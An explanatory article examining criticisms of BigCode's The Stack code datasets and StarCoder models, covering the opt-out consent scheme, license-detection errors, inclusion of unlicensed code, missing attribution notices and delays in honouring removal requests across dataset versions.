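# Criticisms of BigCode's data consent and openness claims

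## What BigCode built and what it promised

BigCode is a research collaboration, led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, that develops language models for writing code. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download, and ServiceNow sells software for managing office work. The two companies announced the project on 26 September 2022. Its best-known products are The Stack, a very large dataset of source code that programmers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, and StarCoder, a family of code-writing models trained on that dataset. BigCode presented both as open and as respectful of the wishes of the programmers whose work it used. The disputes about the project are mostly about how accurate those two descriptions are.

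### An answer to secret training data

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), BigCode's own account of how it made decisions, traces the idea for BigCode to a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Their inspiration was BigScience, an earlier open collaboration that had released the language model BLOOM in July 2022. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the steering committee. The original core team came entirely from the two companies, which also supplied the computing clusters and the equivalent of about six full-time employees. Volunteers joined working groups and task forces, and the steering committee made the final decision when a group could not agree.

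The project had 675 participants by May 2023 and later more than 1,200, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product*. BigCode called this open governance but restricted who could join. In its founding announcement, ServiceNow's *BigCode*, the project invited people with "a professional AI research background" and expected most of them to belong to a university or a company's research arm. BigCode brought guest experts into some discussions, but having code in the dataset did not qualify a hobbyist for membership.

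BigCode's founders opposed secrecy about the data used to train code models. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li et al., 2022), the paper that introduced their dataset, reviewed existing models and found that outsiders could seldom inspect the training data. OpenAI had trained Codex on 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories (a repository is a project's collection of files) without releasing the data or disclosing its licensing. CodeGen's developers released their model but withheld a 217 GB Python dataset. The largest of the few public datasets, CodeParrot, held 873 GB, and its creators made no attempt to exclude code whose license requires something in return. BigCode offered more than three times as much data, filtered by license and open for anyone to inspect.

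*Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) later explained that when companies keep training data secret, programmers cannot find out whether their work was used, social scientists cannot examine the data for bias, and rival developers cannot tell whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it.

### What a license permits, and what it leaves open

Copyright gives the author of a program control over copying it, and a software license sets out what everyone else may do and under what conditions. A very small repository, for example, might be a public GitHub page with one forty-line file that converts dates from one calendar to another.

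If the author puts the file under the MIT license, a company may copy it into a product, alter it and sell the result without publishing its own code. The company must include the author's copyright notice and the license text with the copy, a condition known as an attribution clause. Licenses that require little more than this, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, are called permissive. The GPL also lets the company use and sell the code, but if the company distributes a program built on the file, it must offer that program's source code under the GPL too. This requirement is called copyleft. If the file has no license, the author keeps all rights by default, so the company may read the published code but do little else with it.

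Training a model fits none of these cases neatly. The process adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts the forty lines well. The finished model does not contain the file as such, but it may later produce something very close to it, with no notice attached. People who argue about this tend to run three questions together:

- Does the license permit the use?
- Does copyright law require permission for it at all?
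- Did the author agree to it?

The MIT license on the calendar file looks generous apart from its notice requirement, but copyright law may make the license irrelevant. Kocetkov and colleagues surveyed the debate in 2022. One side held that a model is a derivative work of its training data, so the model and its output must follow the terms of every license in that data. Advocates of copyleft pressed this hardest, but others argued the same for permissive licenses, which would mean that even the MIT version carries a duty to credit its author. The other side held that developers of code models probably benefit from exceptions such as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If fair use covers training, a company may train on all three versions of the file, including the one with no license.

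Neither answer settles whether the author agreed. In a thread called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* on the forum of NixOS, a version of Linux, one contributor wanted their code removed from The Stack even though they had contributed it under the MIT license. They had accepted that license because it requires copies to include the copyright notice, and they said nobody was upholding that requirement properly.

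Pointing to an MIT license is a weak reply to developers who object that nobody asked them before using their code, but their objection is also a weak argument that the use was illegal. An opt-out lets developers register disagreement, but it can't supply a license where none exists and doesn't affect whether the law required one.

### The promises

BigCode's most prominent promise was about code authors' consent. *Datasets*, the project's public page about The Stack, states the goal of giving people "agency over their source code" by letting them decide whether developers may use it to build and test language models. *BigCode*, the project's article for policymakers on the OECD's AI site, uses a stronger phrase, saying that the project's tools were there to ensure "voluntary participation".

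Hughes and colleagues were more careful, describing the method under the heading "Between implicit and explicit consent". They reasoned that authors who pick an open-source license typically want others to reuse their work, so BigCode took the license as a sign of willingness. But many authors had chosen their licenses before the recent advances in code-writing models, which they could hardly have had in mind. BigCode therefore added Am I in The Stack, a web tool that lets owners look up their repositories and begin a request for removal.

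The heading suggests a midpoint, and I think that flatters the arrangement a little.

Explicit consent would have meant opt-in, with no code in the dataset until its owner agreed. BigCode's middle way is a form of opt-out that filters code by license and then treats owners as willing unless they object, even if they have never heard of The Stack.

ServiceNow's founding announcement promised that "only files from repositories with permissive licenses" would go into the dataset. For the 30 programming languages in the first release, Kocetkov and colleagues had 29.6 TB of code under any license or none, of which 3.1 TB was permissively licensed. They also trained small test models on the Python files and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. With near-duplicates removed, the model trained on permissive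 code solved 37% of the problems, compared with 44% for the model trained on all the code. The permissive model still matched a Codex model of similar size, which solved 36%, so the loss in performance seemed acceptable.

BigCode said it left out GPL-licensed code because copyleft's supporters had objected strongly to machine learning on their code. It deferred to the objection without deciding whether it was legally right, and so used the license largely as evidence of what authors wanted.

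The Stack includes code whose licenses require attribution, which contradicts part of the official account. Hughes and colleagues wrote that BigCode kept only licenses without an attribution clause, because nobody can guarantee that a model will credit the code behind its output. But MIT and Apache 2.0, the two licenses BigCode detected most often, both have such a clause, and The Stack's terms of use tell people who download it to respect attribution clauses. BigCode partly addressed the problem with a search tool that lets users check whether a model's output matches code in The Stack and find its source.

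BigCode said it would release its datasets, models and experiments "with permissive licenses back to the community". StarCoder's license is not quite permissive, because it forbids a list of harmful uses. Anyone who accepted the terms could download the data, and people had done so 50,200 times by early May 2023. This openness also let outsiders search The Stack for their own files and complain about particular ones, a kind of criticism that OpenAI largely escaped with Codex.

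BigCode also planned to release a new version of the dataset about every three months, without the code whose owners had objected. It said that if it could no longer maintain the dataset, it would stop distributing it in its current form.

### The first collection

A ServiceNow team collected the code before the project was public. It extracted every repository name that appeared between January 2015 and March 2022 in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. Kocetkov and colleagues reported 220.92 million names. The team was able to download 137.36 million of those repositories, about 62%. Owners had since deleted some of the others or made them private. The downloads contained 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were unique, totaling 92.36 TB.

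Roughly nine in ten files were exact copies of other files in the collection. Programmers constantly reuse each other's work, which complicates any scheme that gives repository owners control, because the person who wrote a file may own only one of the many repositories that contain it.

The license filter removed most of the remaining data. Automated detection, whose accuracy critics later disputed, found no license in about 82% of the repositories, MIT in 9.6%, and Apache 2.0 in 2.7%. BigCode excluded the repositories with no detected license from the first releases.

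The downloads ran from November 2021 to June 2022, and the public announcement came in September 2022. Developers could therefore have a say in the dataset only after their code had been copied.

### Six versions, two makers

The Stack has since gone through several versions. In the table, the dates up to March 2023 come from BigCode's *Milestones*, and the sizes are from before near-duplicates were removed.

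| Version | Date | Size | Source | License rule | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | October 2022 | 3.1 TB | GitHub | Permissive, plus three weak copyleft licenses by mistake | BigCode |
| v1.1 | December 2022 | 6.4 TB | Same collection | Permissive | BigCode |
| v1.2 | March 2023 | 6.4 TB | Same collection | Permissive | BigCode |
| v1.3 | 2026 | Not stated | Same collection | Permissive | BigCode |
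| v2 | February 2024 | 67.5 TB | Software Heritage | Permissive or no license | BigCode |
| v3 | July 2026 | 113.7 TB | New GitHub crawl | Permissive or no license | Hugging Face's code research team |

The mistake in v1.0 involved licenses such as the MPL, which require people to share their changes to the licensed files but not the rest of the program. BigCode removed code under these licenses in v1.1 and widened its list of permissive licenses from 18 to 193. Version 1.3, a clean-up of the old dataset, came more than three years after v1.2. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives no exact release date for v1.3, but says it leaves out repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026 and those of users and organizations no longer on GitHub.

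The larger break came with v2, which dropped BigCode's founding promise, kept in v1, to use only permissively licensed code. BigCode drew v2 from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and Lozhkov and colleagues stated that the main difference from v1 was the inclusion of files with no license.

BigCode produced v1 and v2 of The Stack, while v3 comes from Hugging Face's own code research team, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out. The two groups overlap. Anton Lozhkov, Loubna Ben Allal and Leandro von Werra worked on both v2 and v3, and Hugging Face credits the BigCode community's work on filters, the detection of personal information and data governance. Criticism of v3 therefore applies only partly to BigCode. BigCode began admitting unlicensed files in v2, and v3 relies on the same opt-out tool. But Hugging Face's team chose to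 run a new crawl of GitHub in 2025 and to publish a full corpus that, as Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns, may still contain email addresses and access keys that people had left in their public code.

Critics' main objections to the project are that opting out puts the work on developers, that the license filter let in code nobody had permission to reuse, that StarCoder's license is not an open-source license, and that the pay of the workers who labelled personal information in the data deserves scrutiny.

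## The dispute over opting out, from 2022

BigCode released The Stack in late October 2022. On 15 November it launched Am I in The Stack and offered developers a way to opt out. Some of the first people to use the procedure objected to it. At that stage they filled in a web form that asked why they wanted to opt out. Li (2023), a ServiceNow researcher in BigCode's core team, later put a few of the answers on a slide. One was "It should be opt-in instead of opt-out". Another person thought it unfair of BigCode to use the code without paying for it. Hughes and colleagues reported other motives. Some developers worried that someone would trace a model's output back to them and hold them liable, and some considered their code too poor for a model to learn anything from.

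### From username to removal

In March 2023 BigCode simplified the opt-out procedure, which now runs through GitHub. A repository owner enters her GitHub username in a tool called Am I in The Stack and chooses a version of the dataset, and the tool lists the repositories it finds under that name. A link then opens a draft request on GitHub with those repositories already filled in. Hughes and colleagues say this takes two clicks for anyone who is logged in. The owner can remove any repository from the request if she is content to leave it in the dataset, or write "all" to withdraw everything. BigCode also accepts requests to remove commits (records of individual code changes) and GitHub issues (discussion threads attached to a repository). Each request is itself a public issue, so anyone can read it.

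BigCode then checks whether the account that posted the request owns the repository. If so, it records the request and leaves the code out of later versions. The Turing Way, an online handbook for data scientists, describes this stage as a queue.

The check takes little effort because a program can do it, and it follows GitHub's rule that the owner of a repository controls it. But it only establishes who controls an account. The owner may not have written the code, and the person who wrote it may no longer have the account. Deleted accounts mattered more from v2 onward because, as the developers warned in BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?*, Software Heritage's archive includes repositories that have since disappeared from GitHub. Someone who no longer has their account has to email BigCode instead.

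### What a removal leaves in place

If someone else has copied the calendar file into another repository, as the MIT license allows, the owner's opt-out request does not remove the copy. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this and called such copies challenging to eliminate. Exact copies made up most of the files in the first collection.

Finding the copies has since become easier. In the full corpus of v3, Hugging Face stores each distinct file once, with a list of every repository that contains it, and gives near-duplicates a shared number, so its team could trace the calendar file through the whole collection. It is harder to decide whether the team should delete every copy, because the stranger has permission to publish theirs and may be glad for models to learn from it.

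Opting out of v2 also deletes less than a developer might expect, because the file stays in the Software Heritage archive. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, BigCode released v2 as a list of identifiers, and users fetched the files themselves from the archive. Opting out only removes an entry from that list.

A late opt-out request also does not change a model that has already been trained. BigCode trained StarCoder on v1.2 of The Stack and StarCoder2 on v2.0.1. Hughes and colleagues described removing particular information from a trained model as an unsolved technical problem. BigCode could train a new model without the withdrawn code, but training StarCoderBase, the model from which it made StarCoder, took 320,256 GPU hours.

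Lozhkov and colleagues applied opt-outs to the source code, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), issues and Jupyter notebooks in StarCoder2's training data, but not to posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The standard request text in a 2024 version of Am I in The Stack nevertheless included an option to remove Stack Overflow data. BigCode may have added that option after training the model.

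BigCode relies on its terms of use to update copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face makes users agree to replace their copy with the latest usable version, which the maintainers are supposed to name in a thread on the dataset's page and announce by email. Leandro von Werra (lvwerra) opened the thread, *Latest version of The Stack*, without naming a version, and nobody had added one by December 2025. The only other message came from a user promoting a 1.4 TB dataset for training code models, which they had built from a reduced copy of The Stack. It did not mention opt-outs.

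### The case for asking first

In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on The Stack's Hugging Face page, a critic wrote that the dataset should have been opt-in from the start. The thread also included a request for a code repository equivalent of robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers what to leave alone.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that The Stack was a practical middle ground and "more transparent, open & consensual" than the usual practice of secretly scraping all of GitHub. He said an opt-in dataset would be great too and asked whether anyone could lead the work. The critic quoted a dictionary definition of consent and said they had never given any. Delangue asked whether it would be better for companies to train in secret and offer no opt-out. The critic called this a false dichotomy, since BigCode could have asked permission.

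The critic is right that Delangue's comparison with competitors doesn't show that a developer's silence counts as agreement. Delangue does have a good case that BigCode treated developers better than its competitors did, since OpenAI never let programmers look up their files in Codex's training data.

Neither of them estimated how asking for permission first would have changed the dataset. The first collection came from 137 million repositories, and most of their owners would probably never have answered a request. An opt-in dataset would then consist largely of code from people who follow news about AI, and it might be too small to train a competitive model. This is a serious practical reason to prefer opt-out, but anyone who relies on it has to accept that BigCode went ahead without most owners' consent.

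A later commenter in the same thread regarded the Apache 2.0 license as effectively consent where copyright is concerned, because it expressly grants a copyright license. But research that goes before an ethics board often has to meet the standard of informed consent, under which people know the likely consequences before they agree, and the people who wrote the license some twenty years earlier could not have described the consequences of language models. The commenter thought The Stack was far better than what many companies do privately, but still didn't think it fair to call it consensual. They argued that developers lacked a license that would let them express a view on training, and that Hugging Face could help to write one.

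### What the small numbers measure

BigCode's main evidence that developers accepted the arrangement comes from interviews and workshops held between January and March 2023. Hughes and colleagues reported that most of the 50 participants felt neutral to positive about having their permissively licensed data used for training. All the participants liked Am I in The Stack, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out.

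BigCode recruited these people from the Alan Turing Institute, the Turing Way community, an Open Data Day workshop and a Mozilla Festival session on data rights. They came mainly from North America and Europe and had jobs such as research scientist, community manager and software engineer. Jennifer Ding, who co-wrote the governance card, worked at the Turing Institute. People who attend a session on data rights are perhaps more likely than most to find fault with a data policy, so their approval is some evidence in its favor. But they had all heard about The Stack from the people running the research, whereas most repository owners had heard nothing. They were also commenting on permissively licensed code, a year before BigCode began to include code with no license.

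Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. This figure is also reassuring, but it would be more so if BigCode had notified owners individually. The publicity that Hughes and colleagues describe consisted mostly of Twitter posts, webinars and meetups at machine-learning conferences, and they don't estimate how many owners it reached. For StarCoder2, BigCode announced the training run on X (formerly Twitter), updated the lookup tool and set a deadline of 20 November 2023 for opt-out requests. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations, which contained 22,066 of the collection's roughly 654 million files, or 0.003%.

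The number of opt-out requests rose steeply afterwards. A commenter in *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 on GitHub. An undated count by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists 1,664 (*GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*). Neither figure includes requests sent by email or through the original web form, and one person can post several requests. Part of the rise probably came from greater awareness, because angry posts about v2 spread among programmers in 2024. But v2 also included unlicensed code, which gave more people a reason to object.

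Even 1,700 requests is tiny beside the 224 million repositories in v3, but that reveals little about people's wishes. Spawning, a company that keeps an opt-out registry for creative works, shows why. *Consent by Design*, a Hugging Face blog post, puts the registry's total at about 80 million opt-outs, of which individual artists made only about 40,000. Most of the rest came through partnerships with platforms. The count depends heavily on whether a platform can opt out on its users' behalf or each person has to find a form. By the same reasoning, a low response to an opt-in version of The Stack would not have shown that developers were hostile to it.

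### Three months, then forty-one

BigCode planned to apply new opt-out requests about every three months, and at first it did. Version 1.1 left out code whose owners had opted out by 15 November 2022, and v1.2 extended the cut-off to 9 February 2023. The commit history of BigCode's *the-stack-metadata* (2023) shows that opted-out repositories were removed for v1.2 on 13 March.

The next cut-off for v1 was 29 July 2026, more than 41 months after the previous one. The original schedule would have included about thirteen updates in that time. The oldest open requests on GitHub date from March 2023, after v1.2's cut-off, so it seems no request filed through the GitHub procedure affected v1 until v1.3 came out.

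Meanwhile, BigCode applied opt-out requests to v2 in November 2023 and removed more code in v2.1. It had warned that the three-month schedule might change with the volume of requests. But v1.2 stayed online throughout, and BigCode should have updated it or, as planned, withdrawn it. People were still downloading v1 in the summer of 2026, 23,755 times in one month.

Version 1.3 partly fixes the problem by removing repositories from accounts that no longer exist. This helps people who had left GitHub and so could not pass the username check. The removal came within weeks of v3's release and a new round of complaints, but Hugging Face gives no reason for it in the changelog.

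For v3, Hugging Face says it applied opt-outs before release and will apply new ones before each patch release. It has set no interval this time. On 27 July 2026, the changelog still had only one entry, for v3.0.

### The complaints of 2024

Software Heritage's role in v2 drew the archive into the dispute. In March 2024, Ian Eure asked the developers of Guix, a free-software operating system and package manager, how to keep software out of the archive altogether (*Concerns/questions around Software Heritage Archive*, Eure 2024). Eure, who had written programs that Guix distributes, wanted "absolutely nothing to do with" Software Heritage after learning that BigCode had used its archive for StarCoder2. Eure also said that opt-out requests had gone unanswered for almost a year and that Hugging Face had honored only one.

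A developer who posts on Mastodon as scy made a similar complaint that year, pointing out that 99.8% of the requests were still open. One closed request in about 500 would give that percentage, so Eure and scy may well have been looking at the same data.

Eure's figure was wrong as a count of removals. BigCode had removed repositories for 44 people before it trained StarCoder and for 91 users and organizations before it trained StarCoder2. BigCode could delete code without closing the issue that requested it, but developers who never received an answer had little reason to assume it had done so. The commenter who counted 1,700 requests thought the earliest were still pending because the code was still there.

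On 20 April Eure reported that Hugging Face had begun to honor requests but was "still very far behind", and that it left the code in older versions.

Eure also accused Software Heritage of endorsing a model that broke the archive's own rules. In October 2023, Software Heritage (2023) had set three conditions for training language models on its archive. Developers must release the model under a suitable open license and identify the training data precisely, and authors should "where possible" be able to exclude their code before training begins. Software Heritage's *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024) called StarCoder2 "fully aligned" with these principles.

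That claim is defensible on consent. BigCode had an opt-out procedure, set a deadline and removed the code of people who met it. But the condition is weak, because it doesn't require anyone to tell authors that the procedure exists or to answer those who use it. Eure's remaining objections concerned unlicensed code and missing attribution.

The argument on the Guix list was still going in June, when Ludovic Courtès, who founded Guix, tried to end it in *Next Steps For the Software Heritage Problem* (Courtès, 2024). He said he was unhappy about the spread of language models, but he accused the critics of shooting the messenger. Anyone may use Software Heritage's archive for any purpose, he wrote, and Hugging Face had chosen to follow the archive's principles when it could have scraped everything without asking, as he said Microsoft and other AI companies did. He has a point, since Eure could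 identify the repositories in the training data only because BigCode had published a way to look them up. But this argument, which Delangue also made, is a reason to blame Hugging Face less than its competitors. It doesn't address the complaints of people who were waiting for a removal.

The treatment of old versions is harder to defend. In *Legal issue(s)*, a report on v2's Hugging Face page, arborelia wrote that the lookup tool showed their repositories as gone from v2.1, but that Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which contained them. BigCode had also trained StarCoder2 on v2.0.1. Preserving a record of that version is reasonable, because otherwise nobody could check what the model had learned from. But BigCode requires everyone who downloads The Stack to replace outdated copies, and an outdated copy was still available from the source. The only reply in the thread came from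 another user, who promised to leave arborelia's repository out of their own training runs.

Arborelia added that copyright is not an opt-out system. Another report with the same title, *Legal issue(s)*, argued that an opt-out process is no defense to infringement.

### Who may opt out a shared project

The release of v3 in July 2026 exposed a problem with removing code from organizations' repositories, which faster processing would not solve. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a thread on the NixOS forum, a contributor to the NixOS organization's repositories wrote that all of them were in the dataset, but only someone with enough privileges in the organization could request their removal.

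Others on the forum disagreed about whether anyone should opt out. One participant argued that people with strong views on how others use their work should speak up when a project chooses its license. Another saw little point in removing code, since commercial models had surely learned from it already. The contributor replied that a request had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. The participant who offered to put the matter on the NixOS Steering Committee's agenda encouraged training on their own contributions, because it would make models better at Nix, the system's configuration language.

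BigCode's procedure cannot satisfy both contributors because it treats each repository as having one owner. GitHub described the general problem in a submission to a workshop on AI controls held by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. It wrote that software often has many authors whose contributions are hard to separate, which leaves unclear who should be entitled to declare an opt-out. GitHub favored a standard that would let developers state an opt-out inside the repository, on any hosting platform. This resembles the robots.txt idea that critics of The Stack raised in 2022, and owners would not have to find each dataset's form. A dissenting contributor would still need the project's maintainers to accept the notice.

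Removing only one person's lines would require a record of who wrote each line. Git, which programmers use to track changes, keeps such a record, but for v3 Hugging Face collected only a snapshot of each repository, without its history.

By 26 July 2026, nobody had posted a Steering Committee decision in the thread, and nobody from Hugging Face had replied. Someone had also asked what happens to forks, the copies of a repository that other users keep under their own accounts. Hugging Face's crawler downloaded forks that had at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. If NixOS does opt out, its code could stay in the dataset through popular forks until the forks' owners object too.

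## The dispute over license detection and unlicensed code, from 2022

Developers need to opt out only if BigCode has already decided that it may take their code. For v1, it decided this using license-detection software, which let some GPL code through. For v2, it also changed the rule to allow code with no license. Critics object to the software's mistakes and, more strongly, to the new rule.

### How BigCode sorted v1

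BigCode first looked for a license in GH Archive, which records one if the owner has chosen it through GitHub's web interface. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, about 12% of the repositories had such a record, but Kocetkov and colleagues reported 26.4 million, or 19%. The lower figure seems more likely, because they also counted 112.5 million repositories with no detected license, which is more than the 110.9 million that the higher figure leaves without a record.

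For the rest, BigCode ran go-license-detector, a program that scans a repository for files that look like licenses and returns likely licenses with a confidence score. BigCode excluded the repositories in which the program found no license, about 81% of the total.

BigCode counted a repository as permissive only if every license file in it was permissive. It applied a looser rule to individual files, storing each distinct file once and keeping it if at least one repository containing it was permissive.

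Suppose the calendar file's author publishes it under the GPL, and a stranger copies it into a project with an MIT license. The stranger has no right to change the file's license, but under BigCode's rule the copy in the MIT repository is enough for the file to be included. The dataset then offers GPL code as permissively licensed, although its author labelled it correctly.

Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledged that this could happen and asked users to report such files. They had chosen the rule in order to keep permissive files that people had copied into GPL projects, which is legal and common. Requiring every repository to be permissive would have excluded those files. Neither rule depends on which repository had the file first.

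The weak copyleft code in v1.0 came from a simpler mistake. BigCode had put the MPL, EPL and LGPL on its own list of permissive licenses, and someone pointed this out after the team had finished its experiments. The affected files made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, so the team didn't repeat the experiments, but ServiceNow announced that the files would be removed. The corrected version came out five weeks after the first release and used the Blue Oak Council's published list of permissive licenses instead of BigCode's own. The correction was prompt, but it was also easy, since anyone could spot the error by reading a list of 18 licenses, which isn't possible with the labels on 317 million files.

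### Unlicensed code comes in

For v2, BigCode found license information in GH Archive for only about 3% of repositories. It examined the others with ScanCode, which compares text with an index of more than 32,000 license texts and variants, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licensing in AI datasets, models and applications. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023) reports that industry generally assumes ScanCode is the state of the art, but mentions no independent benchmark confirming this.

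Lozhkov and colleagues described the procedure, which Hugging Face's team kept for v3 with newer versions of the tools:

1. Pick out files whose names suggest that they contain or mention a license, such as LICENSE, MIT.txt or README.md.
2. Run ScanCode on those files and record the licenses it detects.
3. Apply each license to every file in the same folder and the folders below it. A license at the top of a repository covers everything, while one in a subfolder covers only that part.
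4. Label each file as permissive, non-permissive or without a license, and drop the non-permissive ones.

In v3, a file covered by several license files gets all of their licenses, and Hugging Face drops the file if any of them conflicts with the permissive ones.

Lozhkov and colleagues said they excluded code under commercial licenses because its creators did not intend it for commercial use. They said they excluded copyleft code because they were unsure what its community thought about training language models on it, and because there was relatively little of it. In the same passage they announced that they were including unlicensed files, but gave no reason.

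BigCode probably included unlicensed code to get more data, since most repositories in its first collection had no detectable license. For 32 popular languages, the amount of code left after removing near-duplicates rose from 0.88 TB in The Stack v1 to 6.46 TB in v2, though some of the increase came from v2's newer and larger source.

The resulting filter is hard to defend as a way of respecting permission. BigCode excluded GPL code, which can be reused on certain conditions, but included code whose owners had not permitted any reuse. BigCode had also treated an open-source license as a sign of the owner's willingness, and unlicensed code has no such sign. Perhaps many owners of unlicensed code are students and hobbyists who never thought about licensing and wouldn't mind, but BigCode had no evidence of this for any particular repository.

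arborelia called the copying of unlicensed code an obvious copyright violation. A German developer made a more specific complaint in a social-media thread started by a programmer who posts as mcc. The dataset contained repositories to which the developer had not yet added a license. Under German copyright law, the developer wrote, BigCode could look at them all day but could not reproduce or distribute them without permission. About half of what BigCode had taken from this developer wasn't even code. It consisted of design files for objects and circuit boards that the software had misidentified as programs in the language Prolog.

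The fair-use argument supports training a model more strongly than it supports republishing its training files. Unlike v2, v3 includes the text of the files, so Hugging Face itself now distributes unlicensed code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* warns users that the public has no right to reuse the unlicensed files and that automated license labels are prone to error.

The new rule also made those errors more harmful. When ScanCode misses a GPL license in v2 or v3, BigCode treats the code as unlicensed and includes it, whereas a missed license in v1 led BigCode to exclude a repository it might have used.

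### A GPL notice where nobody looked

Ian Eure found what looks like an example. In June 2024, during the argument on the Guix mailing list, Ludovic Courtès wrote that the dataset contained no copyleft code. Eure replied that Am I in The Stack listed almost every repository Eure had ever hosted on GitHub, including GPL-licensed ones such as hyperspace-el, nssh-el and tl1-mode. These repositories had no LICENSE file, but each source file had a GPL notice at the top.

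Courtès found that the dataset included neither Guix itself nor Coreutils, a set of basic command-line programs. Both are much larger GPL projects with copies on GitHub. He added that leaving out a license file hadn't helped, since the notices in file headers might not be clear enough for a program to detect.

BigCode's method would produce both results. Guix and Coreutils each have a file named COPYING that contains the GPL, so ScanCode would have read it and BigCode would have dropped everything below it. In Eure's repositories, the first step would have found no license file. ScanCode would not have opened the source files that contained the notices, and BigCode would have labelled them as having no license, which would have excluded them from v1.

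Courtès's explanation is therefore a little generous to BigCode, whose procedure didn't include reading the notices, however clear they may have been. Eure's approach was not unusual either. *Missing or ambiguous license headers in several files*, a report in Guix's own bug tracker, describes a notice in every file as best practice in GNU projects and says that the GPL recommends it. The report's practical reason is that people copy files into new projects and leave the license file behind.

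Running ScanCode on every source file would have taken a lot of computation, but a simpler search might have caught many of the notices. Lozhkov and colleagues already searched the first five lines of each file for phrases such as "automatically generated" to discard files no human had written. A similar search for the GPL's name would wrongly remove some files, but it would catch code like Eure's. It would also catch many GPL files that strangers had copied into MIT projects, because the notice is copied along with the file.

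Eure's example shows how the error arises but gives little indication of how often it occurs. Outsiders could not easily count such cases because the lookup tool accepts only a GitHub username.

### Tracing files back to their first project

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025), a larger study, measured a different kind of error by checking which project had each file first. It used World of Code, a research collection that links the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. Git computes a fingerprint from a file's content, so exact copies in different projects have the same fingerprint. The study looked up the fingerprints of the 582.9 million distinct files in v2.

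They found 90.3 million files, or 15.5%, in more than one project. They treated the project with the earliest commit as each file's origin and compared it with the project listed in The Stack. The two differed for 60.9 million files.

A wrong origin often made no difference to the license. For 38.4 million of those files, the listed project and the earliest known project were both permissive or both without a license. The other 22.5 million had a mismatch:

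| Label in v2 | License of earliest known project | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None | 10.26 million |
| None | Permissive | 9.31 million |
| None | Restrictive | 1.87 million |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.02 million |

The mismatches in the last two rows are the most serious, because BigCode meant to exclude restrictively licensed code. They affect 2.89 million files, about 0.5% of the dataset. The last row corresponds to the GPL calendar file in the stranger's MIT project. In the third row, the stranger's project has no license. In a smaller version of v2, which BigCode had filtered more heavily for training, the same two mismatches affected about 286,000 of 87.2 million files, or 0.3%.

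Jahanshahi and Mockus were less worried about the first row, but it matters to a company that uses only the files labelled permissive. Of the 23.1 million files with that label whose listed origin was wrong, nearly half (11.3 million) came from a project with a restrictive license or none, so their label may rest on a license that someone other than the author attached.

The researchers compared licenses only for files that appeared in several projects, so these numbers don't give an overall error rate. The comparison would have missed GPL code that stayed in its original repository without a license file, as Eure's apparently did, so the true number of copyleft files could be higher than 2.89 million.

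The true figure could also be lower. Jahanshahi and Mockus assigned each file the license of the project it came from, and they acknowledged that a project's license may not cover every file in it. The earliest project in World of Code may have copied the file from a private source. An author who publishes a file in a GPL project can also release it under MIT. The 2.89 million are best treated as files that need checking. Half a percent is a respectable result for an automated filter, but it is still a lot of files, and their authors had chosen licenses that BigCode said it would exclude.

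### Who has to restore the notices

Even a perfect license filter would not solve the problem of credit, because BigCode kept code under licenses that require attribution. Hughes and colleagues wrongly stated that it had kept only licenses without an attribution clause. Besides MIT and Apache 2.0, the list that Kocetkov and colleagues published for v1.1 includes the three-clause BSD license, which has a similar condition, and several Creative Commons licenses with "BY" (for attribution) in their names.

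A filter like the one Hughes and colleagues described would have left very little code. Eight of the 20 licenses that BigCode detected most often are on the v1.1 list, and they cover about 18.9 million repositories. Only two of the eight, the Unlicense and CC0, require no credit, and they cover about 670,000 of those repositories, or 3.5%. The statement was probably a drafting error, given The Stack's own terms of use, but it concerned credit, the condition that many authors who use the MIT license care about most.

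Arborelia complained that BigCode leaves users to find the sources of the code and put the licenses back. A permissive license grants rights only to people who follow its terms, arborelia argued, so BigCode could not copy the code without the notices and pass the duty on to others. The NixOS contributor who wanted to leave v3 argued similarly in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* that the dataset presented files without properly connecting them to their copyright notices, and that no copyright information survived once training began.

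Others in that thread were not convinced. One pointed out that the MIT condition applies to copies and "substantial portions" of the software, and doubted that a model would often reproduce enough to count. Another noted that v3 comes with license labels, so Hugging Face hadn't left everything to its users.

A label identifying the license as MIT is some help, but it doesn't satisfy the license's condition, which requires the notice itself, including the copyright holder's name. Kocetkov and colleagues described The Stack as a compilation of source files "including attribution and license notices". That is accurate for notices inside the source files, but many projects put theirs only in a separate LICENSE file. To prepare StarCoder2's training data, Lozhkov and colleagues discarded most plain-text files, keeping only those with names such as "readme", "notes" or "requirements". That rule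 would remove an ordinary LICENSE file. Hugging Face applied nearly the same filters to v3's training subset.

Privacy protection may also remove some of the remaining notices. Hugging Face uses software to detect names and email addresses in the training subset and replace them with placeholders, and mentions no exception for copyright notices. If there is none, the software could delete an author's name from the line that the MIT license requires people to keep.

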